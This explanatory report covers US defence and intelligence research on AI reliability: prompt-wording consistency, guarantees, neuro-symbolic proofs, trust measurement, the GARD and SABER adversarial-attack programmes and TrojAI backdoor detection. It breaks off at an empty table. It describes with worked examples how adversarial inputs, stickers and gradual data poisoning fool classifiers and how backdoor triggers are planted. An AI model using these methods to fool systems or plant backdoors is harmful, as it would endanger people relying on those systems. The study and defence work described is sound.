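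For example, suppose two models are tested on ten questions, each worded in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts. Model A answers eight questions correctly in every wording and answers the other two incorrectly every time. Model B answers four correctly in every wording and the other six correctly in two of the three wordings. Both models score 80%, with 24 correct answers, but across these wordings an operator can rely on model A for eight questions and on model B for only four.

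Researchers at the University of Maryland have measured this effect in real models, apparently with money from DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) programme. *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* announces a grant to three professors at Maryland and New York University but doesn't name the programme. One of the three, Soheil Feizi, also co-wrote *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), whose acknowledgements list a "DARPA AIQ Grant". AI Quantified is therefore almost certainly the source of the $1.8 million. The acknowledgements also list the Navy, the Army, NSF and Meta, so DARPA paid for only part of the study.

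Faghih and colleagues had a language model reword questions from four benchmarks. They threw out rewordings that were too close to the original or that failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. They then gave the questions to 13 models, with randomness in the answers switched off. These are the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Benchmark | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over all wordings | Questions where the result changed with the wording |
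|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

The averages barely change on the factual questions and fall by about four points on the mathematics. But the last column shows that GPT-4.1's result changed with the wording on 15% of the school mathematics problems, so it solved at most 85% of them in every wording, compared with a headline score of 94%. Some of these changes cancel out in the average, because a model that gets one question wrong after a rewording may get another right.

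Bad rewordings could explain part of the effect. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that the two meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. However, a stricter check did not change the conclusions. Faghih and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. Current models may well do better than GPT-4.1, though none of those tested was fully consistent.

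As a remedy, the researchers had each model reword the question before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers to the factual questions. But while GPT-3.5, an older model, went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. Faghih and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it looks worse for someone who has to act on the answers.

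The Maryland and New York team also aims to find out what lets a model handle unfamiliar tasks, and to defend models against deliberate manipulation, a goal DARPA has also pursued in its GARD and SABER programmes. Feizi describes the overall goal as "a certifiable safety net". One of the team's tools is smoothing, which in robustness research usually means running a model on many slightly altered copies of an input and taking the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, researchers can prove that no alteration below a certain size would change it.

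### How a guarantee differs from a score

A score measures how well a system did on the questions it was asked. A guarantee is a proved statement about how it will do on questions it has not yet been asked, and always depends on assumptions.

The simplest kind of guarantee comes from statistics. Suppose testers pick 1,000 questions at random from those that operators will ask, and a model gets 940 right. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy is no more than √(ln 20 ÷ 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, below the measured 94%. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore about 90%.

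This provides knowledge about untested questions, but only about average performance, so it could hold for a model that gets every question about school buses wrong, as long as such questions are rare. It also assumes that operators will keep asking the same kinds of question, and a war is quite likely to change what they ask.

The margin grows quickly if engineers also use the test questions to design the system. For example, they might use 200 test questions to choose the best-scoring prompt, which is an instruction placed before each question. If the prompt is 100 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts. A simple guarantee has to cover every prompt the engineers might have picked, which adds 100 × ln 50,000, or about 1,082, to the top of the fraction. The margin becomes √(1,085 ÷ 400), or 165 percentage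 points. For a model that scored 94%, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is then minus 71%, which is useless because accuracy can't be below zero.

Mathematicians call such a result vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that useful guarantees are hard to get for language models largely because the models have so many parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. It adds that the huge number of possible prompts causes the same problem when there are few test questions. Specifying in advance which prompts are plausible can shrink the margin, because the guarantee can then give less weight to the rest, but this works only if the plausible prompts include good ones.

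DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), gave another reason for distrusting scores. Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and DARPA attributed the apparent suddenness to poor scoring. Suppose a task needs a five-digit answer and the scorer gives credit only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 90% it scores 59%, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a leap. DARPA is right that the scoring can hide steady improvement, but an artillery officer who needs all five digits would still find that the model became useful suddenly.

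### How DARPA tests the guarantees

DARPA divided the work between mathematicians, who make predictions about AI models, and a separate group that checks those predictions, and no organisation can do both. The mathematicians work on three levels. At the lowest level, they predict how a model will do on particular problems close to ones it has already tried. At the middle level, they predict how it will do on a whole class of problems. At the highest level, they look for properties of a model's design that would let them predict which of several models will be best at a skill such as logical reasoning.

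For particular problems, DARPA's target is to predict a test result to within 5%. If a team predicts that a model will get 80% of a new test set right and it gets 78%, the team has met the target. Such predictions would be very useful to a buyer, who could avoid some expensive testing. But they are weaker than the guarantees in DARPA's description of the programme, because even 50 correct forecasts in a row would not prove that the next one will be correct.

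Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract to check the mathematicians' predictions. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a toolkit called MAGNET, which tests them on large datasets and full-scale models. MAGNET can also generate difficult questions from outside the subjects that the predictions were based on. For each system, an "evaluation card" records what the developers claim and under which conditions, so that they can't easily reinterpret the claim after seeing the result.

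DARPA planned two 18-month phases. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a reposted government notice, records an award to the research institute SRI International on 15 May 2025. If the first phase began about then, it would have ended in November 2026. Kitware has published a workshop paper on its evaluation cards, but no scores for the mathematicians' predictions seem to be public. The programme's clearest public result is the Maryland evidence that the problem exists.

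### CLARA: conclusions that carry proofs

In February 2026 DARPA opened CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, the rule-based kind of AI that could print its steps. A neural network can work with messy photographs but can't prove its answers. Automated reasoning can prove its conclusions from logical rules, but only after someone has turned the photograph into facts.

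Companies already combine learned systems with rules, usually by attaching some rules to a language model or another learned system. DARPA's *CLARA* calls this the "tack-on" approach and argues that it gives only weak assurance. DARPA wants the rules and the learned parts to work together throughout. The uses it lists include medicine, finance, supply chains and the "kill web", a military term for linked sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

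Grosof, who manages CLARA, gives a one-line example of a rule for the kill web: don't target something if it is too close to a school bus. Suppose that a drone's software has to apply this rule, and "too close" means within 100 metres. For one proposed target, the proof might run like this:

1. The classifier gives object B a 30% chance of being a school bus.
2. Any object with a chance of 5% or more counts as a bus.
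3. Therefore B counts as a bus.
4. B is 60 metres from the proposed target.
5. The software must reject any target within 100 metres of a bus.
6. Therefore the software must reject this target.

A person who has never studied logic can follow every line and object to any of them. An officer who thinks 5% is too high can change line 2 without retraining the network. Engineers can also prove that the software will never approve a target while its own records contain a bus within 100 metres, as they can with a rule that protects listed hospitals.

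Lines 1 and 4 come from outside the proof, which doesn't show that B is a bus, that the distance is right, or that the classifier detected every object in the picture. If a sticker on the bus lowers the classifier's estimate to 1%, the software can approve the target with a valid proof. If 200 of 10,000 proposed targets have a bus nearby and the classifier misses 4% of those buses, the rule stops 192 of the 200 attacks and lets the other eight through with valid proofs.

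CLARA's closer integration could reduce that number a little. If three objects near a target have chances of 2%, 3% and 4% of being a bus, a filter added afterwards that looks at each object separately would let all three pass, because none reaches 5%. Rules that work with the probabilities can calculate the chance that at least one is a bus. If the three are independent, it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96), or 8.7%, and the software could reject the target on that basis. The 8.7% would be wrong if the classifier's estimates were wrong, for example if it gave a 2% chance to objects that turn out to be buses a fifth of the time.

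The two parts can also learn together. Grosof cites DeepProbLog, an existing system in which a neural network reads handwritten digits and probabilistic rules draw conclusions from them. If the rules add two digits and the total is wrong, training sends the error back through the rules to the network, which gets better at reading digits even though nobody has labelled them individually. A classifier trained this way might also learn from the rules about buses, but photographs of a town are much harder to classify than single digits.

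Computing time is another obstacle. To describe completely how 600 yes-or-no statements depend on each other, a system may need a probability for each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than any computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten that don't affect each other, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, probabilities. Grosof sees this kind of structure as a way to make the reasoning practical. But it requires assuming that the groups are independent, and if two of them do affect each other, the software may base its proofs on a false description of the world.

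His best evidence that rules can work at scale is a 2015 pilot on a banking regulation, which he took part in. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, mostly manual process and gave about a hundredth as many false alarms. His example from the pilot consists of written rules, so we can't tell from it how reliable such proofs are when a neural network supplies the facts.

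In the first phase of DARPA's CLARA programme, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, and in the second it must add another kind of machine learning. Every output needs an automatic proof, and the error rate must be no higher than that of the best existing system. The combined system must also make correct decisions more often than a conventionally built one, including in unusual cases. Without this last requirement, a system could meet the others and still be wrong as often as the systems it replaced. An independent group will check the results and set problems for the teams to solve at hackathons.

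Grosof classifies CLARA as basic research, but DARPA makes the awards as other transaction agreements for prototypes, with a feasibility study followed by an optional proof of concept, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA (2026) moved the deadline for proposals to 17 April and expected work to begin on 22 June. The first phase lasts 15 months and the second nine, so the first full assessment is due in autumn 2027 at the earliest.

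### Measuring trust against reliability

A better proof or explanation won't help if the soldier using the system ignores it. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, criticises defence researchers for trying to build trust into the machine instead of studying trust directly. The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), launched in 2023 by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, does study it directly. At the time, there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

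*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Soldiers may act on a bad drone's mistakes if they trust it too much, or leave a good drone unused if they trust it too little. Calibration doesn't make a system safe, because a soldier who rightly distrusts a bad drone also has calibrated trust.

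To measure calibration, researchers need one number for the machine and another for the person. Many studies measure trust by reliance, meaning how often people go along with the system. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls this work useful but identifies problems with it. One is that a person's reliance can match the system's reliability even if the person can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose a drone makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right, and two soldiers each accept 70, matching the drone's reliability. The first chooses at random and, on average, accepts 49 right recommendations and 21 wrong ones. The second has learned when the drone fails, and accepts 65 right ones and five wrong ones. Researchers can tell the soldiers apart only by recording which recommendations each accepted.

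An Army laboratory did the centre's main fieldwork on weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire. The machines included armed drones and armed four-legged robots. Researchers spent a month with one group of soldiers and attached recorders and cameras to their uniforms. They also built a virtual battlefield based on the terrain and errors they had seen in earlier exercises, and used it to measure how 26 soldiers performed and how much they relied on the machines.

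The team wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from civilians or from young service members with little field experience. It asked soldiers, among other things, whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks where a mistake could kill someone. When the researchers checked which answers went together, they found four groups. Three covered whether the machine did its job, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained questions that were worded in favour of trust but counted against it in the analysis. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not clearly measure trust, perhaps because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

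The live-fire event came closest to a direct test of calibration. Researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups and gave each group a drone system with a different success rate. If trust was calibrated, the soldiers with the worst system should have come to trust it least. The exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. In a separate trial of the armed robot, only four of six soldiers zeroed its weapon and finished a round of practice. These failures had some use, since they showed soldiers what the equipment was like, but 18 people in three groups would be a small sample even if everything had worked. The researchers published before finishing their analysis and reported no comparison of trust between the groups.

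The centre has also produced a guidebook on building and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice published it in April 2025, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). It covers whether the system is trustworthy and whether its operator trusts it. The four probably had to write their advice on operator trust before the Army team had a working questionnaire.

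## What have DARPA's programmes on attacks against AI found?

Knowing when a drone tends to fail helps a soldier less when an enemy causes the failures on purpose. DARPA has run two large programmes on attacks against AI. In GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), researchers found that defences which had looked strong often failed when the attack changed slightly. They released free software for exposing such weaknesses, but found no general defence. In SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), teams attack military vehicles and drones to find out whether laboratory attacks work in the field. No results from SABER seem to be public.

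### How a small change flips an answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an AI system gets it wrong. To define it exactly, let x be the original input, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and let y be its correct label. The attacker adds a list of changes, δ, but can't change any number by more than a limit, ε. A loss function, L, measures how wrong the system's answer f(x + δ) is. The attacker's problem is then:

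maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

An attack on a linear classifier is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier multiplies three inputs by the weights 1, −2 and 3, adds the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. For the inputs 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.3, so it reports a tank. An attacker who can move each input by 0.1 lowers the first and third, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The inputs become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the score falls to 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.3, so the classifier no longer reports a tank.

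The score has moved by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3), or 0.6, which is the most any permitted change could move it. The attacker can therefore flip every decision with a score less than 0.6 from zero, but no others.

The same sum helps explain why images are so vulnerable. If a linear classifier has a million inputs and its weights average 0.01 in size, changing each input by 0.001 can move the score by 10, though nobody would notice the change in the picture.

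A neural network has no such simple formula. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, move all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, and repeat. This search can miss the most harmful change, so a failed attack doesn't prove the network is safe. The limit ε doesn't apply to stickers, which change a few pixels by a lot.

### GARD's teams and tools

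DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in January 2019. According to MeriTalk, the announcement described the field as "increasingly pessimistic", because defending a system seemed harder than attacking it. New attacks appeared as soon as researchers developed defences against the old ones. DARPA's example was an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. The call for proposals, which has the same title as the programme, asked for theory, algorithms based on sound principles, and better ways to evaluate defences.

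About 15 organisations took part in GARD. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team, with Intel as prime contractor for four years. Bruce Draper, the computer scientist who managed the programme, said that universities did most of the work on new defences, and that companies and the research organisation MITRE did most of the work on testing. In the Open Source Initiative's interview *How to secure AI systems*, he said that all of GARD's research was public.

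Draper wanted civilian developers to have the defences too. He said an enemy who could make self-driving cars crash could tie up a major city without attacking any military target. He also admired cryptography, where researchers publish their methods so that others can try to break them.

Unlike the first phase of Explainable AI, GARD had a shared test platform. It was one of four public resources that DARPA (2021) described.

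| Resource | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Armory | A platform on which testers run known attacks against a defence, then vary the scenario and run them again |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | A software library of attacks and defences for developers, which existed before GARD |
| APRICOT | A dataset for studying how well printed patches mislead object detectors in real scenes |
| Google Research's Self-Study repository | A set of defences that don't work, on which researchers can practise finding the fault |

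Besides attacks that alter inputs, ART lets developers study attacks that tamper with training data, copy a model by querying it, or reveal what was in its training data.

### Why defences looked stronger than they were

According to DARPA, researchers in the field often believed that a defence would work against many kinds of attack, then found that it failed against even minor variations.

Suppose, for example, that the designer of the linear classifier adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.1. A standard attack program changes each input by 0.001 to find out which direction lowers the score. The rounding removes these changes, so the score stays at 0.3 and the program stops without finding an attack. The designer reports that the attack never succeeded. But an attacker who moves each input by the full 0.1 still gets a score of −0.3, because the new values survive the rounding.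 The rounding has stopped the test from detecting that the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

The practice defences from Google Research are broken examples of common ideas, meant to be studied so that people learn to catch mistakes like this one. For a fair test, a designer has to attack the new defence as an enemy who knew about it would.

GARD's public record is more informative about how to test defences than about which one to use. DARPA's summaries give no scores for individual defences, so we can't tell from them how much the best ones improved on those available in 2019. In 2024 Matt Turek of DARPA called the programme's defences "state-of-the-art", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, but that only compares them with other defences and doesn't establish how well they work.

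### What GARD left unsolved

Draper didn't expect anyone to find a permanent defence. He hoped many developers would use ART, so that when a new attack appeared, someone would write a defence and everyone could install it quickly. Companies handle ordinary software flaws in roughly this way, but the approach is less reassuring for an army, which might first meet a new attack in battle.

He also thought that practice had got ahead of theory. In a well-designed cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so engineers can say how much security a longer key adds. Researchers have no comparable measure of how much work it takes to fool a neural network. GARD funded mathematical research on this, but Draper said there was "still a long way to go".

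Defences can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose making the vehicle classifier more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 97% to 94%, but cuts its error rate on attacked photographs from 60% to 20%. The robust version makes three more mistakes per 100 ordinary photographs and 40 fewer per 100 attacked ones. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if the enemy attacks more than about 7% of the photographs (3 ÷ 43).

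To make this choice, a commander would need to know how often attacks would happen and how well they would work in the field. GARD's tools could help estimate how well attacks would work, but mostly by simulation. DARPA's funding for the programme was due to end in 2024. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for 2024 and nothing for 2025. IBM and the company Two Six Technologies planned to keep maintaining the tools.

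### SABER: attacks outside the laboratory

DARPA opened SABER in March 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that in most earlier demonstrations of attacks on AI, researchers had controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy would usually have neither advantage. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the security risks of military AI in real use "remain largely unknown".

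Laboratory results could overstate the danger. A printed patch that works indoors may fail in glare or from the wrong angle, and another sensor may correct the camera's mistake. For example, the light might be suitable 70% of the time, the patch might then fool the camera from half of the angles, and a thermal sensor might fail to correct the mistake in 40% of those cases. If these chances are independent, the attack would succeed 14% of the time.

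But a whole system also has more places to attack than a model on a laboratory computer. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, made this point before he ran the programme, in a paper he co-wrote, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020). It criticised researchers for defending mainly the model and neglecting data collection, training and deployment. It also described "boiling frog" attacks on systems that learn continuously, where the attacker changes the data too gradually for any single step to look abnormal. The retraining in the field that SOCOM asked for could be open to the same kind of attack.

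In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for possible applicants, Bastian (2025) marks eight points at which an enemy could interfere with a system during its development or use, from the scene in front of the camera to the database of training images. Laboratory studies of the model alone could miss most of these points.

SABER uses a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The military already has red teams for ordinary computer security and an established process for using them. According to Bastian's slides, nothing equivalent exists for AI, and DoD has no test ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

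An attack counts in SABER only if it works through the AI. For example, corrupting a vehicle's sensor data so that its AI steers badly would count, but taking over the steering directly would not. The programme covers systems that interpret data, such as image classifiers, and excludes language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that industry was already red-teaming language models but was neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used on the battlefield.

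### How DARPA scores the red team

Bastian hypothesises that a red team with the latest tools for attacking AI can assess a military system more effectively than a team without them. The tools combine AI techniques with physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare (interfering with sensors or signals).

The test consists of two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments that last a week. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. The team doesn't get passwords or copies of the models in advance, and DARPA plans to vary how much the team knows about each system.

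In month one of each exercise, the team uses only existing tools, and its score becomes the baseline. It then adds the tools that SABER's researchers have built. The targets are scores 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, gives this formula:

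score = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from zero to one. The three θs are weights that add up to one, and DARPA can change them between the exercises.

Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 15 km/h under attack, so P is 0.75. T is 0.6, C is 0.4, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The score is 1 ÷ (0.375 + 0.15 + 0.1), or 1.6, and the month-nine target is 2.24. The team could reach the target by slowing the vehicle to just under 8 km/h, or by leaving it at 15 km/h and cutting both the time and cost of the attack by about 71%. The second result would matter to a commander because an enemy can use a cheap attack more often. But each attack would do no more damage than before.

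With these weights, an attack that did nothing would also score well. If P is 1 and the attack takes almost no time or money, the score is about 2.0, which is 25% above the baseline and enough to meet the month-six target. DARPA can avoid this by giving more weight to performance. With weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost, the useless attack scores 1.25 and the original attack 1.43. The call for proposals doesn't give the weights. Outsiders would need them, along with the separate figures for damage, time and cost, to interpret a reported improvement.

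Another weakness of the baseline comparison is that the red team will know the vehicle much better in month nine than in month one, so its score might rise even without new tools. DARPA could separate the two effects by giving a second team the same practice but only the old tools. The published plan has no such team, so a 40% improvement would be weaker support for the hypothesis than it sounds.

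The results might not apply to other machines either. Bastian argues that they should, because the ground vehicle and the drone differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. Methods that work on both are more likely to work on a third machine, but two is a small sample.

### Who takes part, and what is public

SABER has three groups. Research companies build the attack tools, and one of them is supposed to combine them into one toolkit. The developers of the vehicle and the drones, called the blue teams, provide the systems. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centres attached to universities, plans the exercises and uses the tools. Bastian wants to eventually have software that recommends which attacks to try on a given system.

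In early 2026 BAE Systems won a SABER contract worth $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin one worth $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware, which also checks the mathematicians' predictions for AI Quantified, leads work on physical attacks. In its announcement, it also promises techniques to protect against attacks, although DARPA had excluded such techniques from the programme.

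DARPA had hoped to start the programme in November 2025. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a record of the Lockheed contract, gives a start date of 1 February 2026 and lists 51 bids. DARPA's schedule puts the first exercise, with ground vehicles, in months 5 to 13. If the programme began with that contract, this exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments due in June, August, November and February. The drone exercise would follow from March 2027.

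The absence of results so far could mean that the exercise hasn't finished, but outsiders may never see the most useful results. SABER's researchers need DARPA's approval to publish anything, and people who attend the exercises need a security clearance of SECRET or higher, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

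| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Public, with tutorials | DARPA has announced no public release |
| Test method | Public, including software that others can run | DARPA has published the overall design and the formula, but not the weights or the secrecy rules |
| Results | Research papers and general lessons, but no scores for individual defences in DARPA's summaries | None public |

### From general defences to particular machines

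GARD's researchers looked for defences that would work against broad categories of attack on many kinds of system, whereas SABER's are looking for weaknesses in machines that the military could use within one to three years. When an applicant asked whether SABER also covered defence, DARPA replied that it "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the blue teams what it finds, but the programme doesn't include making the systems more robust.

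This makes sense for a military buyer. The Pentagon still had no general defence to install after five years of GARD, and it was buying autonomous vehicles anyway. An official who learns that an attack halves a vehicle's speed can delay the purchase, demand a repair or keep the vehicle away from places where the attack is likely. A safety researcher would gain much less from the same finding, even if DARPA published it, unless someone also worked out why the attack succeeded and whether it would work on other networks.

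The intended users have changed as well. Draper wanted car makers and foreign developers to use GARD's tools. DARPA has named three partners for putting SABER's results to use: the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), an Army office for simulation and training, and U.S. Cyber Command. DOT&E was already following GARD before 2025 and described the programme in *GARD* (2022).

SABER's tools could also be used as weapons. DARPA told applicants that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope". That gives the military a reason to keep the best attacks secret, even though the developers of similar civilian systems would need to know about them to fix the weaknesses. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability, and examines how they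 might affect escalation and the ability to identify an attacker.

DARPA still supports general research into robustness, however. Robustness is one of AI Forge's three research areas, along with interpretability and AI control, according to DARPA (2026).

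## What do the intelligence agencies fund?

Intelligence agencies worry that an enemy could plant a backdoor in a model by interfering with its training, because many of the models they might use were trained by someone else. IARPA, their research agency, has funded two programmes on the weaknesses of AI models. In TrojAI, research teams looked for backdoors from 2020 to 2024. Their detectors did well on most of the test models, but the teams found no reliable way to remove a backdoor or to check the largest language models. BENGAL is about bias, false statements and other faults of language models, and none of its results seem to be public. The five AI programmes that IARPA announced in April 2026 are meant to give analysts new capabilities.

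### The need for a check on finished models

IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme's official description, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. Someone could train it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The agency that acquired it would probably miss this in testing, because few test photographs would show the patch.

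Cleaning the training data would help, but modern datasets are often too large and too public for anyone to check. Developers also adapt models they find online, and a backdoor can survive the adaptation. IARPA therefore wanted software that could examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a backdoor.

The money went to four prime contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Purdue, Indiana, Boston and several other universities did much of the research on the contractors' teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, with help from three other laboratories.

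### Building models with known backdoors

To test a detector, the evaluators needed models whose backdoors they knew. They trained 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Reese managed the programme, and the research and test teams wrote most of the report's chapters.

The first models classified street signs. The evaluators poisoned a model by pasting a coloured polygon onto some pictures of one kind of sign and relabelling those pictures as another kind. They often pasted polygons onto other signs too but left those labels correct, so that the model would learn to misclassify only the chosen kind.

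Later triggers were more varied, including a colour filter over the whole picture and a patch that made an object detector miss a single zebra in a herd. In a simulated world, a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares made an agent walk into the lava. The largest models were language models with up to nine billion parameters.

A badly trained network can look poisoned because it also makes consistent mistakes, and an attacker can find adversarial examples even in a clean network. The evaluators tried to reduce both problems by training accurate models that resisted such attacks. They still had 28,235 models left over that were either not accurate enough or not needed for the tests.

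For each round of the competition, NIST released some models for training detectors and kept the others sealed. In June 2020 it released 1,000 models, used 100 for the test, and held back another 100 to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran without an internet connection. This stopped researchers from inspecting the sealed models and working out the answers by hand.

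NIST later released far fewer training models, with only 12 for the language model round of April 2024. This was more realistic, because an agency that receives a suspicious model is unlikely to have 500 poisoned copies to compare it with.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each model a probability of being poisoned. The programme first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, for which lower scores are better. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer.

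| Probability given to the correct answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

The target for the first round was a score below 0.3465, half what a coin flip would score, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 71% every time would just meet it. Five submissions from four teams met the target on the test models, but only three of them, from two teams, also met it on the models that NIST had held back. Only one of those two teams clearly succeeded, with the best score of 0.225 and a margin of error of 0.098. The other team scored 0.281, but its margin was 0.117, so its true score could have been above the target.

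Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that judges nine models out of ten correctly and is 99% sure every time scores (9 × 0.01 + 4.61) ÷ 10, or 0.47, which misses the target. If its designers cap its confidence at 90%, the score falls to 0.33 and the detector passes, though it makes the same mistake. Teams soon learned to do this and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

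The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The change let researchers concentrate on telling poisoned models from clean ones, but an agency with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against, so it needs a cut-off score and an estimate of how many false alarms to expect.

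False alarms would be a much bigger problem in practice than in these tests, where about half the models were poisoned. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 90% of its alarms are correct. If an agency checks 10,000 models, of which 50 are poisoned, the detector flags 45 of those and 995 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct.

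### Studying the weights

One way to detect a backdoor is to look for unusual patterns in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the largest value, and another learns from labelled examples which statistics suggest a backdoor. This method doesn't require running the network or having any of its data.

A method from the University of California, San Diego, shows why this can work. A classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger makes every kind of input produce the same answer, the row for that answer has to respond to an unusually wide range of features, so its weights tend to have a larger sum. Suppose the sums for five answers are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 4.8. A standard test for outliers divides the gap between 4.8 and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which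 gives 2.5 ÷ 2.9, or 0.86. For five numbers, a result above about 0.71 is suspicious, so the fifth answer is probably the attacker's target.

Weight analysis is fast, but it usually needs a collection of similar models known to be clean or poisoned. It gives the user only a probability and doesn't show the trigger. Reese and colleagues found that the method worked less well on larger networks, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

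### Reconstructing the trigger

The main alternative is trigger inversion, in which a program tries to rebuild the trigger. It takes some clean pictures of one type of sign, such as stop signs, and searches for a small patch that makes the network classify them all as speed limit signs. It then repeats the search for other pairs of signs. Most pairs need a large patch, so if a tiny patch works for one pair, the network may have a backdoor.

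This gives the user something to inspect, but it takes far more computing. A classifier with ten possible answers has 90 ordered pairs of answers to search. For the object detection round of August 2022, a team led by Purdue calculated that existing methods would need about 50 hours per model, but the rules allowed ten minutes. Its own method cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

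These are the best AUC scores that the closing report gives for each approach. A dash means that it gives none.

| Round | Studying the weights | Reconstructing the trigger |
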